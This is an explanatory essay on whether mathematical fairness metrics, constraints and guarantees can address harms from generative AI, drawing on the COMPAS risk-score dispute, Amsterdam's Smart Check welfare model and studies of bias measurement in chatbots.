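# Whether Formal Mathematical Methods Can Address the Ethical Harms of Generative AI

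## What the question is, and how generative systems differ from predictive ones

A formal method, broadly defined, is any approach that states a harm or a safeguard mathematically, as a number to calculate, a condition to impose while training a system, or a property to prove. (Software engineers use the term more narrowly, for proofs that a program meets its design.) Researchers developed many such methods for predictive AI systems, which answer one fixed question, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Generative systems write essays, hold conversations and make pictures, and their output can insult, mislead or copy as well as discriminate. Researchers disagree about whether the mathematics also applies to generative systems, and much of the disagreement stems from differences in how the two kinds of system work.

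### How the two kinds of system work

A predictive system outputs one label or score for a fixed question. To build one for lending, a bank collects records of its past loans. Each record lists the applicant's income, savings, credit score, work history and education, and whether the applicant repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model takes in a new application and returns only a prediction. For every loan it grants, the bank can later check the prediction against whether the applicant repaid.

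A generative system produces open-ended content, such as text or images, that differs from run to run. Michael Kearns, in *Responsible AI in the generative era* (2023), explains text generation with an imaginary poll. A pollster shows a crowd the words "Once upon a time, there was a great" and asks each person for the next word. Many suggest "wizard" or "queen", and hardly anyone suggests "apricot". The pollster picks one answer at random, so that popular answers come up more often, adds it to the sentence and polls the crowd again. Repeating this produces a story, and starting over produces a different one. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, replaces the crowd with a calculation. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents to estimate how likely each possible next word is, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities.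 Image generators rely on a learned measure of how well words and pictures match, which developers can obtain from captioned photographs.

A prediction that a borrower will repay a loan can be checked against what the borrower does, but there is no record of the correct continuation of a fairy tale to check generated text against. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, add that different people can reach contradictory judgments of the same output, and that it is often unclear how generated text leads to anyone's gain or loss.

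### Measuring, constraining and proving

The simplest thing mathematics can do with a harm is measure it. A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number meant to stand for a quality such as fairness. One candidate for the lender is the false-rejection rate, which is the proportion of rejections among applicants who would repay. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women who would repay apply for loans, and the model rejects 50 of the men and 90 of the women. The rates are 5% and 9%, and the gap of four percentage points is a measure of unfairness between the sexes.

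Such a number is only as reliable as the data behind it, which often record a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters. Kearns and Roth's *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020) gives the example of arrests, which stand in for crime in systems that predict reoffending. Where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, arrests overstate the crime there, and a model trained on arrests will reproduce the error.

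A developer can also impose the metric as a constraint. Ordinary training looks for the model *h* with the fewest errors overall. Constrained training looks for the most accurate model among those that meet a condition, which for the lender might be:

minimise error(*h*), subject to |FRR_men(*h*) − FRR_women(*h*)| ≤ 0.01

Here FRR is the false-rejection rate, and the condition keeps the two groups' rates within one percentage point of each other. The most accurate model may not meet this condition, so imposing it can reduce accuracy. Kearns and Roth explain that developers should not expect fairness unless they specify it, because a smaller group contributes less to the total error. Where no model can fit two groups equally well, training for low average error therefore favours the larger one.

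A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Kearns gives the example of a hidden mark that identifies machine-written text. At each step, the developer secretly divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list, each with about half the probability, and lets the model draw only from the green one. A person who doesn't know the lists will choose a green word about half the time. The chance that all ten words of a human sentence are green is ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. For twenty words, it is about one in a million. Unlike a measurement, the proof establishes this without testing millions of human sentences, but it holds only if the lists stay secret and the writer's choices fall evenly and independently between them.

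More ambitious guarantees follow the same pattern. Differential privacy is a proved limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, set out to find proofs that AI systems are safe. Any such proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

### From the loan applicant to Dr. Hanson

Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works with Amazon, wrote his essay in the first half of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. It remains one of the clearest statements of the problem, partly because he had spent years proposing mathematical definitions of fairness and training methods to enforce them.

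Formal methods work for his loan model. The lender can define fairness as near-equal false-rejection rates for men and women, or across age groups, train for it, and audit the result by estimating each group's rate. It also controls the training data, which consist only of past lending decisions. The audit is a little harder than the essay makes it sound, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It has to estimate the false-rejection rate from the loans it did grant, but that rate is still a clearly defined quantity.

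Kearns then tries to apply the same idea to a chatbot that is asked to continue a sentence in which Dr. Hanson studies a patient's chart. By analogy with the loan model, fairness might mean that the chatbot refers to Dr. Hanson as "he" and "she" about equally often, so that it doesn't reinforce the stereotype that doctors are men. But the same should then hold for nurses, firefighters, accountants, pilots and carpenters, and the list of tests has no obvious end. Equal pronouns also make little sense if the prompt gives Dr. Hanson a beard, and they are wrong if it concerns a player in the Women's National Basketball Association. Other differences are harder to test for than pronouns. A model might write about women in a slightly cooler tone than about men, which the language-analysis tools of 2023 were too coarse to detect reliably.

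The growing list is a problem of labour, which more computing could ease. The beard and the basketball player are a different sort of problem, and a definition that Truong and colleagues take from political philosophy helps to locate it. They call a system fair when

F(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

for any two groups *s* and *s*′ and every value of *d*. Here *b* is the benefit or harm a person receives and F is its distribution. The letter *s* stands for traits that ought not to matter, and *d* for features that justify different treatment. In lending the blanks are easy to fill: *b* is approval, *s* is gender, and *d* is whether the applicant would repay. Among applicants who would repay, men and women must then have the same chance of approval, which is the lender's rule again. For Dr. Hanson the equation is just as well formed, but it is hard to say what goes into it. Dr. Hanson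 does not exist and receives nothing. Any harm falls on readers, or on women who might become doctors, and in an amount nobody has recorded. Playing in a women's league surely belongs under *d*, but someone has to put it there, and has to do so again for every other subject a user might bring up.

Kearns expected the difficulty to shrink as generative models were put to specialised uses. He wrote that these uses were perhaps the greatest defence, because specific goals make sensible choices easier. A marketing firm might use a language model as a virtual focus group, describing imaginary customers and asking which of two products each would prefer. The firm would want all toxic language removed, but it would want to keep the correlations between gender and taste, which a general fairness rule might erase, because the focus group depends on them. Likewise, a bank could test a generative model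 specifically for lending before using it, much as it would test a predictive model.

That was a forecast from the first months of the technology's wide use, and Kearns's own later writing complicates it. In *Responsible AI in the wild*, a December 2023 article in Amazon Science, he and Aaron Roth described their work on Amazon's commercial AI services, where formal definitions had turned out to be relevant but "only one component" of a long chain of data, models and customers. Speech transcription is a narrow use, and its developers can test error rates across accents. But a hospital floor may have imaging equipment that hums at a pitch absent from every test, and the noise may raise errors more for some accents than for others. In a later Amazon Science essay, *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*, Kearns describes a different difficulty with AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf.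 He writes that good formal languages already exist for stating what an agent may do with someone's accounts and passwords, but that it is hard to help people express what they want in those languages, since most could not write down even their own rules for when to lock the office door.

### Kinds of harm

The loan and pronoun examples also involve different kinds of harm. Allocative harm comes from an unfair distribution of goods or chances, such as loans or jobs. *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that excludes candidates by year of birth. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays, ignores or demeans people or groups. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which credits the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues, cites image searches for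 "doctor" that returned more men than women. Such results don't directly deny anyone a job, but they may change how people think of a group, and so the group's standing in society.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides the behaviour behind representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Stereotyping need not be hostile, since praise for a "model minority" also treats a group's members as all alike. Erasure includes denying that a group exists, as when a text says bisexuality isn't real. The paper also distinguishes a system's output from the output's effect in the world, and locates the harm in the effect. Metrics for representational harm usually count outputs, so the harm has to be inferred from the count. Lending requires less inference, because a refused loan is itself the loss.

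A third category, content harm, covers injury from what a generated text or image contains, whether or not it concerns a social group. The category includes hallucinations, which are plausible false statements produced by a language model. Kearns's example is a list of scientific papers that he never wrote. The category also includes instructions for building a weapon and faked voices that persuade people to share bank details, both of which Ezzell lists among the risks of generative AI. *Ethics Testing* (2026) draws a similar line between harmful content and discrimination, and finds few or no methods for systematically generating tests for harmful content. The categories overlap. A generated joke about an ethnic group can be both a representational harm and a content harm, and if a recruiter relies on a biased summary of an applicant, the harm becomes allocative.

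### Three questions and two positions

We can compare even very different attempts to address the harms of generative AI mathematically by asking who chose the definition, what the mathematics guarantees, and what harm remains when that guarantee holds.

The choice of definition is easy to overlook because a finished metric looks technical. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that measuring demeaning text requires several decisions before any counting starts. Someone must pick the groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then decide which patterns of language count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and how to add them up. Each decision leaves something out. Wallach and colleagues want these decisions written down separately from the measuring tools, so that people who do not build AI systems, including those the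 text might demean, can debate them. At present, according to Truong and colleagues, researchers often choose the definition ad hoc.

In the lending example, the bank chose the definition of fairness, perhaps under legal advice. The mathematics keeps false-rejection rates nearly equal for men and women, provided that applicants resemble those in the audit. The bank still refuses some creditworthy people of both sexes, and the condition does not cover the interest rate that successful applicants pay. The developer chose the hidden watermark, which provides strong evidence that a machine wrote a passage, but the passage may still be false or cruel.

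Advocates of formal methods, notably Kearns and Roth, hold that developers should define values such as privacy and fairness exactly and build them into algorithms, because developers cannot expect a trained model to have a property they did not ask for. They grant that no single definition captures everything people mean by privacy, but argue that an exact, partial one lets people see and debate the trade-offs. In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, they add that auditors with exact definitions know what to look for, and that designing algorithms to meet those definitions keeps auditing from becoming "a game of whack-a-mole".

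Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that each existing technical framework for fairness either does not extend to a general-purpose language model or is infeasible in practice, because populations, uses and sensitive traits combine in too many ways. For example, a developer who removes gender information to make lending fairer may also remove information needed to answer a medical question. Their argument is conceptual rather than a mathematical proof, and they still see value in evaluating a model for one specific context.

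## Risk scores: fairness defined by error rates

Many American courts use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentences. One of the most popular is COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant). Defendants answer a questionnaire at the jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and each side had a statistic that supported its claim. Within a year, researchers had proved that the two statistics express different ideas of fairness, and that a score can rarely satisfy both.

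### Two readings of one table

The journalists studied Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. Anyone whom police arrested for a new offence within two years counted as reoffending. Scores of 5 and above counted as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. For Black and white defendants the counts were:

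| | Black, low risk | Black, higher risk | White, low risk | White, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Each group has its own two-by-two table. A false positive (FP) is a person with a higher-risk label who did not reoffend, and a true positive (TP) is one who did. A false negative (FN) is a person with a low-risk label who reoffended, and a true negative (TN) is one who did not.

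The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the proportion of people labeled higher risk among those who did not reoffend. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The false negative rate, FN/(FN + TP), is the proportion of people labeled low risk among those who did reoffend. It was lower for Black defendants, at 28%, than for white defendants, at 48%. ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on these two gaps. COMPAS tended to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate the risk of white defendants.

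Northpointe grouped defendants by their risk label instead of by whether they reoffended. Its measure was the positive predictive value, TP/(TP + FP), the proportion of people labeled higher-risk who went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own counts, this was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge could give the label roughly the same weight for both groups. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the journalists had relied on statistics that ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending.

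Northpointe also accused the journalists of choosing their samples badly, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the choice. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the two-year data set contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the error rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but it lowers predictive value, which depends on the mix of outcomes. If the overall error rates stay at their published levels, the overall predictive value falls from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the higher-risk label looks less reliable than either side thought.

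Both sides wanted group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal across social groups, but they disagreed about which statistic.

### Why a score cannot satisfy both

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from the definitions. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a proportion *p* reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The score catches a proportion 1 − FNR of the reoffenders and wrongly labels a proportion FPR of everyone else, so

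TP = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) and FP = *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR.

The predictive value fixes the ratio between them. If 60% of higher-risk labels are correct, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones, and in general FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two expressions into this ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates have to differ.

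Suppose each group has 3,000 people, and the score has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both. In the first group, half the people reoffend. The score correctly labels 975 of those 1,500 as high risk. With a predictive value of 60%, it also wrongly labels 650 of the 1,500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, 40% reoffend. The score correctly labels 780 of those 1,200 and wrongly labels 520 of the other 1,800, so the false positive rate is 29% rather than 43%, even though nobody treated the groups differently at any step.

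In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Any score with equal predictive value for these two groups would have had unequal false positive or false negative rates. Changing the cutoff does not remove this conflict. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to have a high score as white defendants who did not reoffend.

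This explains the disparity, but the disparity can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives defendants labeled higher-risk the longest permitted sentence and those labeled low-risk the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the two sentences are a year apart, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not.

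She also calculated that, to give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping predictive value equal, the score would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to give up equal predictive value, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

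- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

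A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its reoffending rate *p*, so that

*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, or equivalently *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*.

If *y* is less than 1, then *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *x*/(1 − *y*). This ratio is the same for both groups, so both groups have the same *p*. If *y* is 1, then *x* is 0, so every reoffender has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

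Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the facts are close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem holds however someone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge who estimates risks as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to drop.

### Enforcing one definition

A developer who has chosen a definition of fairness can enforce it during or after training. The lender's limit on the gap in false-rejection rates, for example, applies during training. A common way to impose such a limit is to train the model to minimize its total error plus a penalty for the gap, and to raise the penalty until the gap is small enough.

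Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model alone and adjust the decisions that follow from it. Their main criterion, equalized odds, is

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1,

where *Ŷ* is the prediction, *A* the group and *Y* the actual outcome. In words, both error rates must be equal across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only among people with the favourable outcome, as the lender's rule does among borrowers who repay. Among all the ways of adjusting the predictions that meet the criterion, they choose the one with the lowest expected cost of errors. For a model that produces a score, this can mean a separate cutoff for each group. Equalized odds may also require some randomness, since a single cutoff per group usually cannot match two error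 rates at once.

ProPublica's table has enough data to test this. If both kinds of error count equally, the best adjustment of the COMPAS labels changes some of them at random, moving about 15% of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk to low-risk and about 19% of the white defendants labeled low-risk to higher-risk. Both error rates are then 38% in both groups. The proportion of correct labels falls from 65% to 62%. Predictive value stays at 63% for Black defendants but drops from 59% to 51% for white defendants, which widens the gap that Northpointe cared about.

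A court seems very unlikely to accept a lottery of this kind. The full ten-point scores hold more information than two labels, so an adjustment that used them could rely more on cutoffs and less on chance. Hardt and colleagues also see an advantage in the lost accuracy, because the institution that makes the decisions bears the loss and so has a reason to collect better data about the group it predicts badly. A perfectly accurate predictor would meet their criterion with no loss of accuracy, but it would generally not meet the cruder requirement that equal proportions of each group receive loans.

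### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam later tried to build a system around a definition of fairness chosen in advance. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had already begun designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for closer review. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since recipients have to repay anything they receive in error.

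The newspaper Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project together. Their sources included several versions of the model, which the city disclosed on request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical account. The article that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest narrative.

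Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand the applicant's bank statements or visit the home unannounced, though a flag did not mean a refusal.

The city had several measures of fairness to choose from. For its original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

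| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP)/everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | FP/everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | FP/(FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | FP/(FP + TP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate (one minus the predictive value) and worse for non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

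That is a defensible reason, but the chosen measure also shows the smallest gap of the four. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not need investigating. That proportion was smaller among the non-Dutch applicants in these data, so an 18-point gap in the false positive rate becomes a 4-point gap in the false positive share. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would probably care more about the gap in the false positive rate.

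#### Bias, correction and reversal

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the results without consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

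To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. This weakened the association between a foreign background and errors in the training data. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, said the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes that claim.

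In 2023 the city ran a pilot for several months on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

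Lighthouse Reports has a likely explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real cases, so a cutoff that suited the training data was too low for the pilot. The city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications leave fairly few wrong flags in each group. In any case, the reweighting had equalised a statistic for one set of past applicants, and the method did not guarantee that it would stay equal for people who applied a year or more later.

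Even on the test data, reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and it made the model worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it describes the wider false discovery gap as mathematically guaranteed, on the grounds that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. Smart Check still had little room to narrow several gaps together, because its accuracy was getting worse.

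Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that a pilot had shown to be heavily biased. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said this was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

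### Objections to fairness as a statistic

Researchers who study these measures acknowledge some of their limits. All the measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth, and for COMPAS that outcome is arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without being arrested, and if police catch one group more often than the other, every rate in the table is off by an unknown amount. Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can have the same statistics but different causes, so that one seems fair and the other unfair. No test based only on groups, predictions and outcomes can tell them apart.

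Other critics object to the approach as a whole. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of a whole social setting, not of software. They describe five "traps" for researchers. The framing trap is to study a model's output and leave out the people who act on it. The textbook chapter *Science and Technology Studies* illustrates this with a judge, whose ruling has consequences that a risk score alone does not, so an evaluation has to cover how judges use the score. The portability trap is to move a tool to a setting it was not designed for. The formalism trap is to take a formula for the full meaning of fairness, which also involves proper procedure and the chance to contest a decision. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. The solutionism trap is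 to assume that the remedy must be technical.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, made an objection of the last kind. Its members influenced the model, for example by having age removed from the variables. But in March 2022 they told the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Changing the false positive share could not have resolved that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. He had also warned that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to groups such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

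Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, came to doubt the methods in it. In a 2022 lecture, *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, he argued that researchers currently use quantitative methods mainly to justify the status quo and that the methods do more harm than good. One of his reasons is that what counts as evidence of discrimination is a subjective choice. In the COMPAS data, for example, Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio was 1.7. The data cannot settle which figure is the better measure of discrimination. An analyst who regards prior offences as neutral will prefer the second, but if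 heavier policing produced some of those records, the adjustment hides part of the discrimination it was supposed to measure.

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) accepts the theorems but questions how they frame the problem. They assume that one group reoffends more often and that a high score brings punishment, and they address only how to distribute the errors. Green calls this approach formal fairness. His alternative, substantive fairness, also considers what social conditions produce the difference between the groups and whether the decision has to do so much damage to the people it goes against. The second point applies to risk scores because some agencies use them to decide who should receive support. A false positive then means giving help to someone who did not need it, which is a much smaller wrong than jailing someone needlessly, even though the error rate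 is the same.

These two cases give a good deal of support to Kearns and Roth's reply to such criticism, which is that an exact definition lets people see the trade-offs and argue about them. Chouldechova's identity showed that a better score would not satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, and it quantified the trade-off in each alternative. In Amsterdam, measurement exposed bias in the first model and among the caseworkers, and showed that the correction had failed. The city stopped because of these results. The critics have a stronger case about questions the measurements don't address, such as whether to screen applicants in this way at all.

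Neither case supports the claim that mathematics can choose a definition of fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Amsterdam's officials chose their definition openly and gave reasons for it, but the people most likely to be investigated rejected the project. Formal methods gave the officials a target they could state and test, and gave the parties to the COMPAS dispute an exact account of why they disagreed. Both results depend on a four-cell table that someone can fill in only if the system makes a yes-or-no prediction and the outcome later becomes known. A chatbot's reply usually isn't a yes-or-no prediction, and there is usually no later outcome to check it against.

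## Chatbots: measuring bias in open-ended text

A chatbot's replies have no outcomes to check against, so researchers measuring bias in them have to decide what to count. They have counted pronouns, loaded words and differences between replies to the same question. These counts often give conflicting results, and some researchers argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the sense that a lender's model can. Others have measured particular biases in real conversations and found them small.

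### Four arguments against a fair general-purpose model

The theorems about risk scores show that a model can rarely satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. In the 2025 version of *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy even one demanding definition across all its uses. Some of their four arguments are much stronger than others.

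The first argument concerns unawareness, the requirement that a model never receive a sensitive trait such as gender. A lender can meet it by deleting the gender column from its records. Goldman Sachs relied on this idea when couples noticed that its Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, replying that gender played no part in its decisions. The text that trains a language model has no such column to delete. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, finds a trip to South America easy. Changing "Portugal" to "a country" keeps the grammar but removes the reason the trip was easy, which is that she could speak Portuguese in Brazil. Text also reveals traits indirectly, and chatbots can often guess the age, location and gender of Reddit users from their posts. This argument comes close to showing that unawareness is logically impossible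 for a language model, because a model trained without any information about gender or nationality could hardly write about people. The loss is small, though, because unawareness is a weak standard even for lenders, whose records may include a postcode that can stand in for race.

Under one definition of fairness to content producers, a search engine should give equally relevant businesses and websites equal exposure. This definition still works when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the user will probably visit one of them. If the user asks how people roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer with information from several websites and send no one to any of them. The chatbot then meets the definition because every site gets equally little exposure, even though the sites lose their readers. Fairness to producers may still be possible, but a new measure of it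 would have to count what the chatbot's owner takes from the sites.

The paper's most important argument concerns populations and uses. Group fairness needs a population in which to calculate error rates. A county's risk score has one, the defendants in that county, but a chatbot serves people in many countries who want different things, and the traits that ought not to matter change with the task. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no model, apart from trivial ones, can be fair on every possible population. That standard is logically impossible to meet, but a developer only needs the chatbot to be fair to the people who actually use it. The obstacle to this narrower goal is the amount of work. Six traits with four categories each make 4,096 combinations, all of which must be checked again for each new use.

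Other definitions of fairness have the same problem. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so someone must decide what counts as similar in each use. Counterfactual fairness requires that the output would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group, so someone must work out what else about the person's life would have been different. Both tasks are hard even for a single use such as lending.

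The last argument is that fairness does not compose, meaning that two fair models can form an unfair system. Suppose two models each approve half of the men and half of the women, and an applicant needs both approvals. If the models approve the same men but different women, half of the men get through and none of the women do. This matters because many products chain models together, as when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator. But the argument shows only that developers can't infer a system is fair from tests of its parts. The system may still be fair, and they can test it as a whole.

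Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of fairness designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems they describe, and they leave open how closely a chatbot could satisfy the existing definitions in practice. So "impossibility" is too strong a word for most of the paper, but it does give good reasons to distrust anyone who calls a chatbot fair without saying to whom and in what use. A developer can still try to measure a specific bias in a specific use, but even that has proved difficult.

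### One model, opposite verdicts

In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) changed the test while using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, freely available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every prompt described a man or a woman who was Christian or Muslim, and who worked or wanted to work as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. The four families of prompts asked for a job applicant's profile, a short story, a bullet-point account of a workplace incident, and a personnel memo assessing a candidate.

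The researchers wrote five versions of the request in each family. They ran every prompt five times at each of two settings, one of which made the model's choice of words more random. Four groups, four jobs, four families, five wordings, two settings and five runs make 3,200 responses. A program then searched the responses for 12 words, including "submissive", "emotional", "quiet", "aggressive", "traditional" and "extremist". It marked a response as stereotyped if any of them appeared. The table gives the percentage of marked responses, out of 200 in each cell:

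| | Applicant profile | Story | Workplace incident | Personnel memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Christian women | 3.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The rates for the worst-affected group are 0.065, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.04. If auditors raise an alarm whenever a group's rate exceeds 0.05, an auditor who asks for stories will raise it for all four groups, while one who asks for memos will raise it for none. The result also depends on the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. When the researchers kept a set of prompts fixed and changed only the seed, the worst group's rate ranged from 0.094 to 0.125, so with a threshold of 0.10, the seed alone would have determined whether an auditor raised the alarm.

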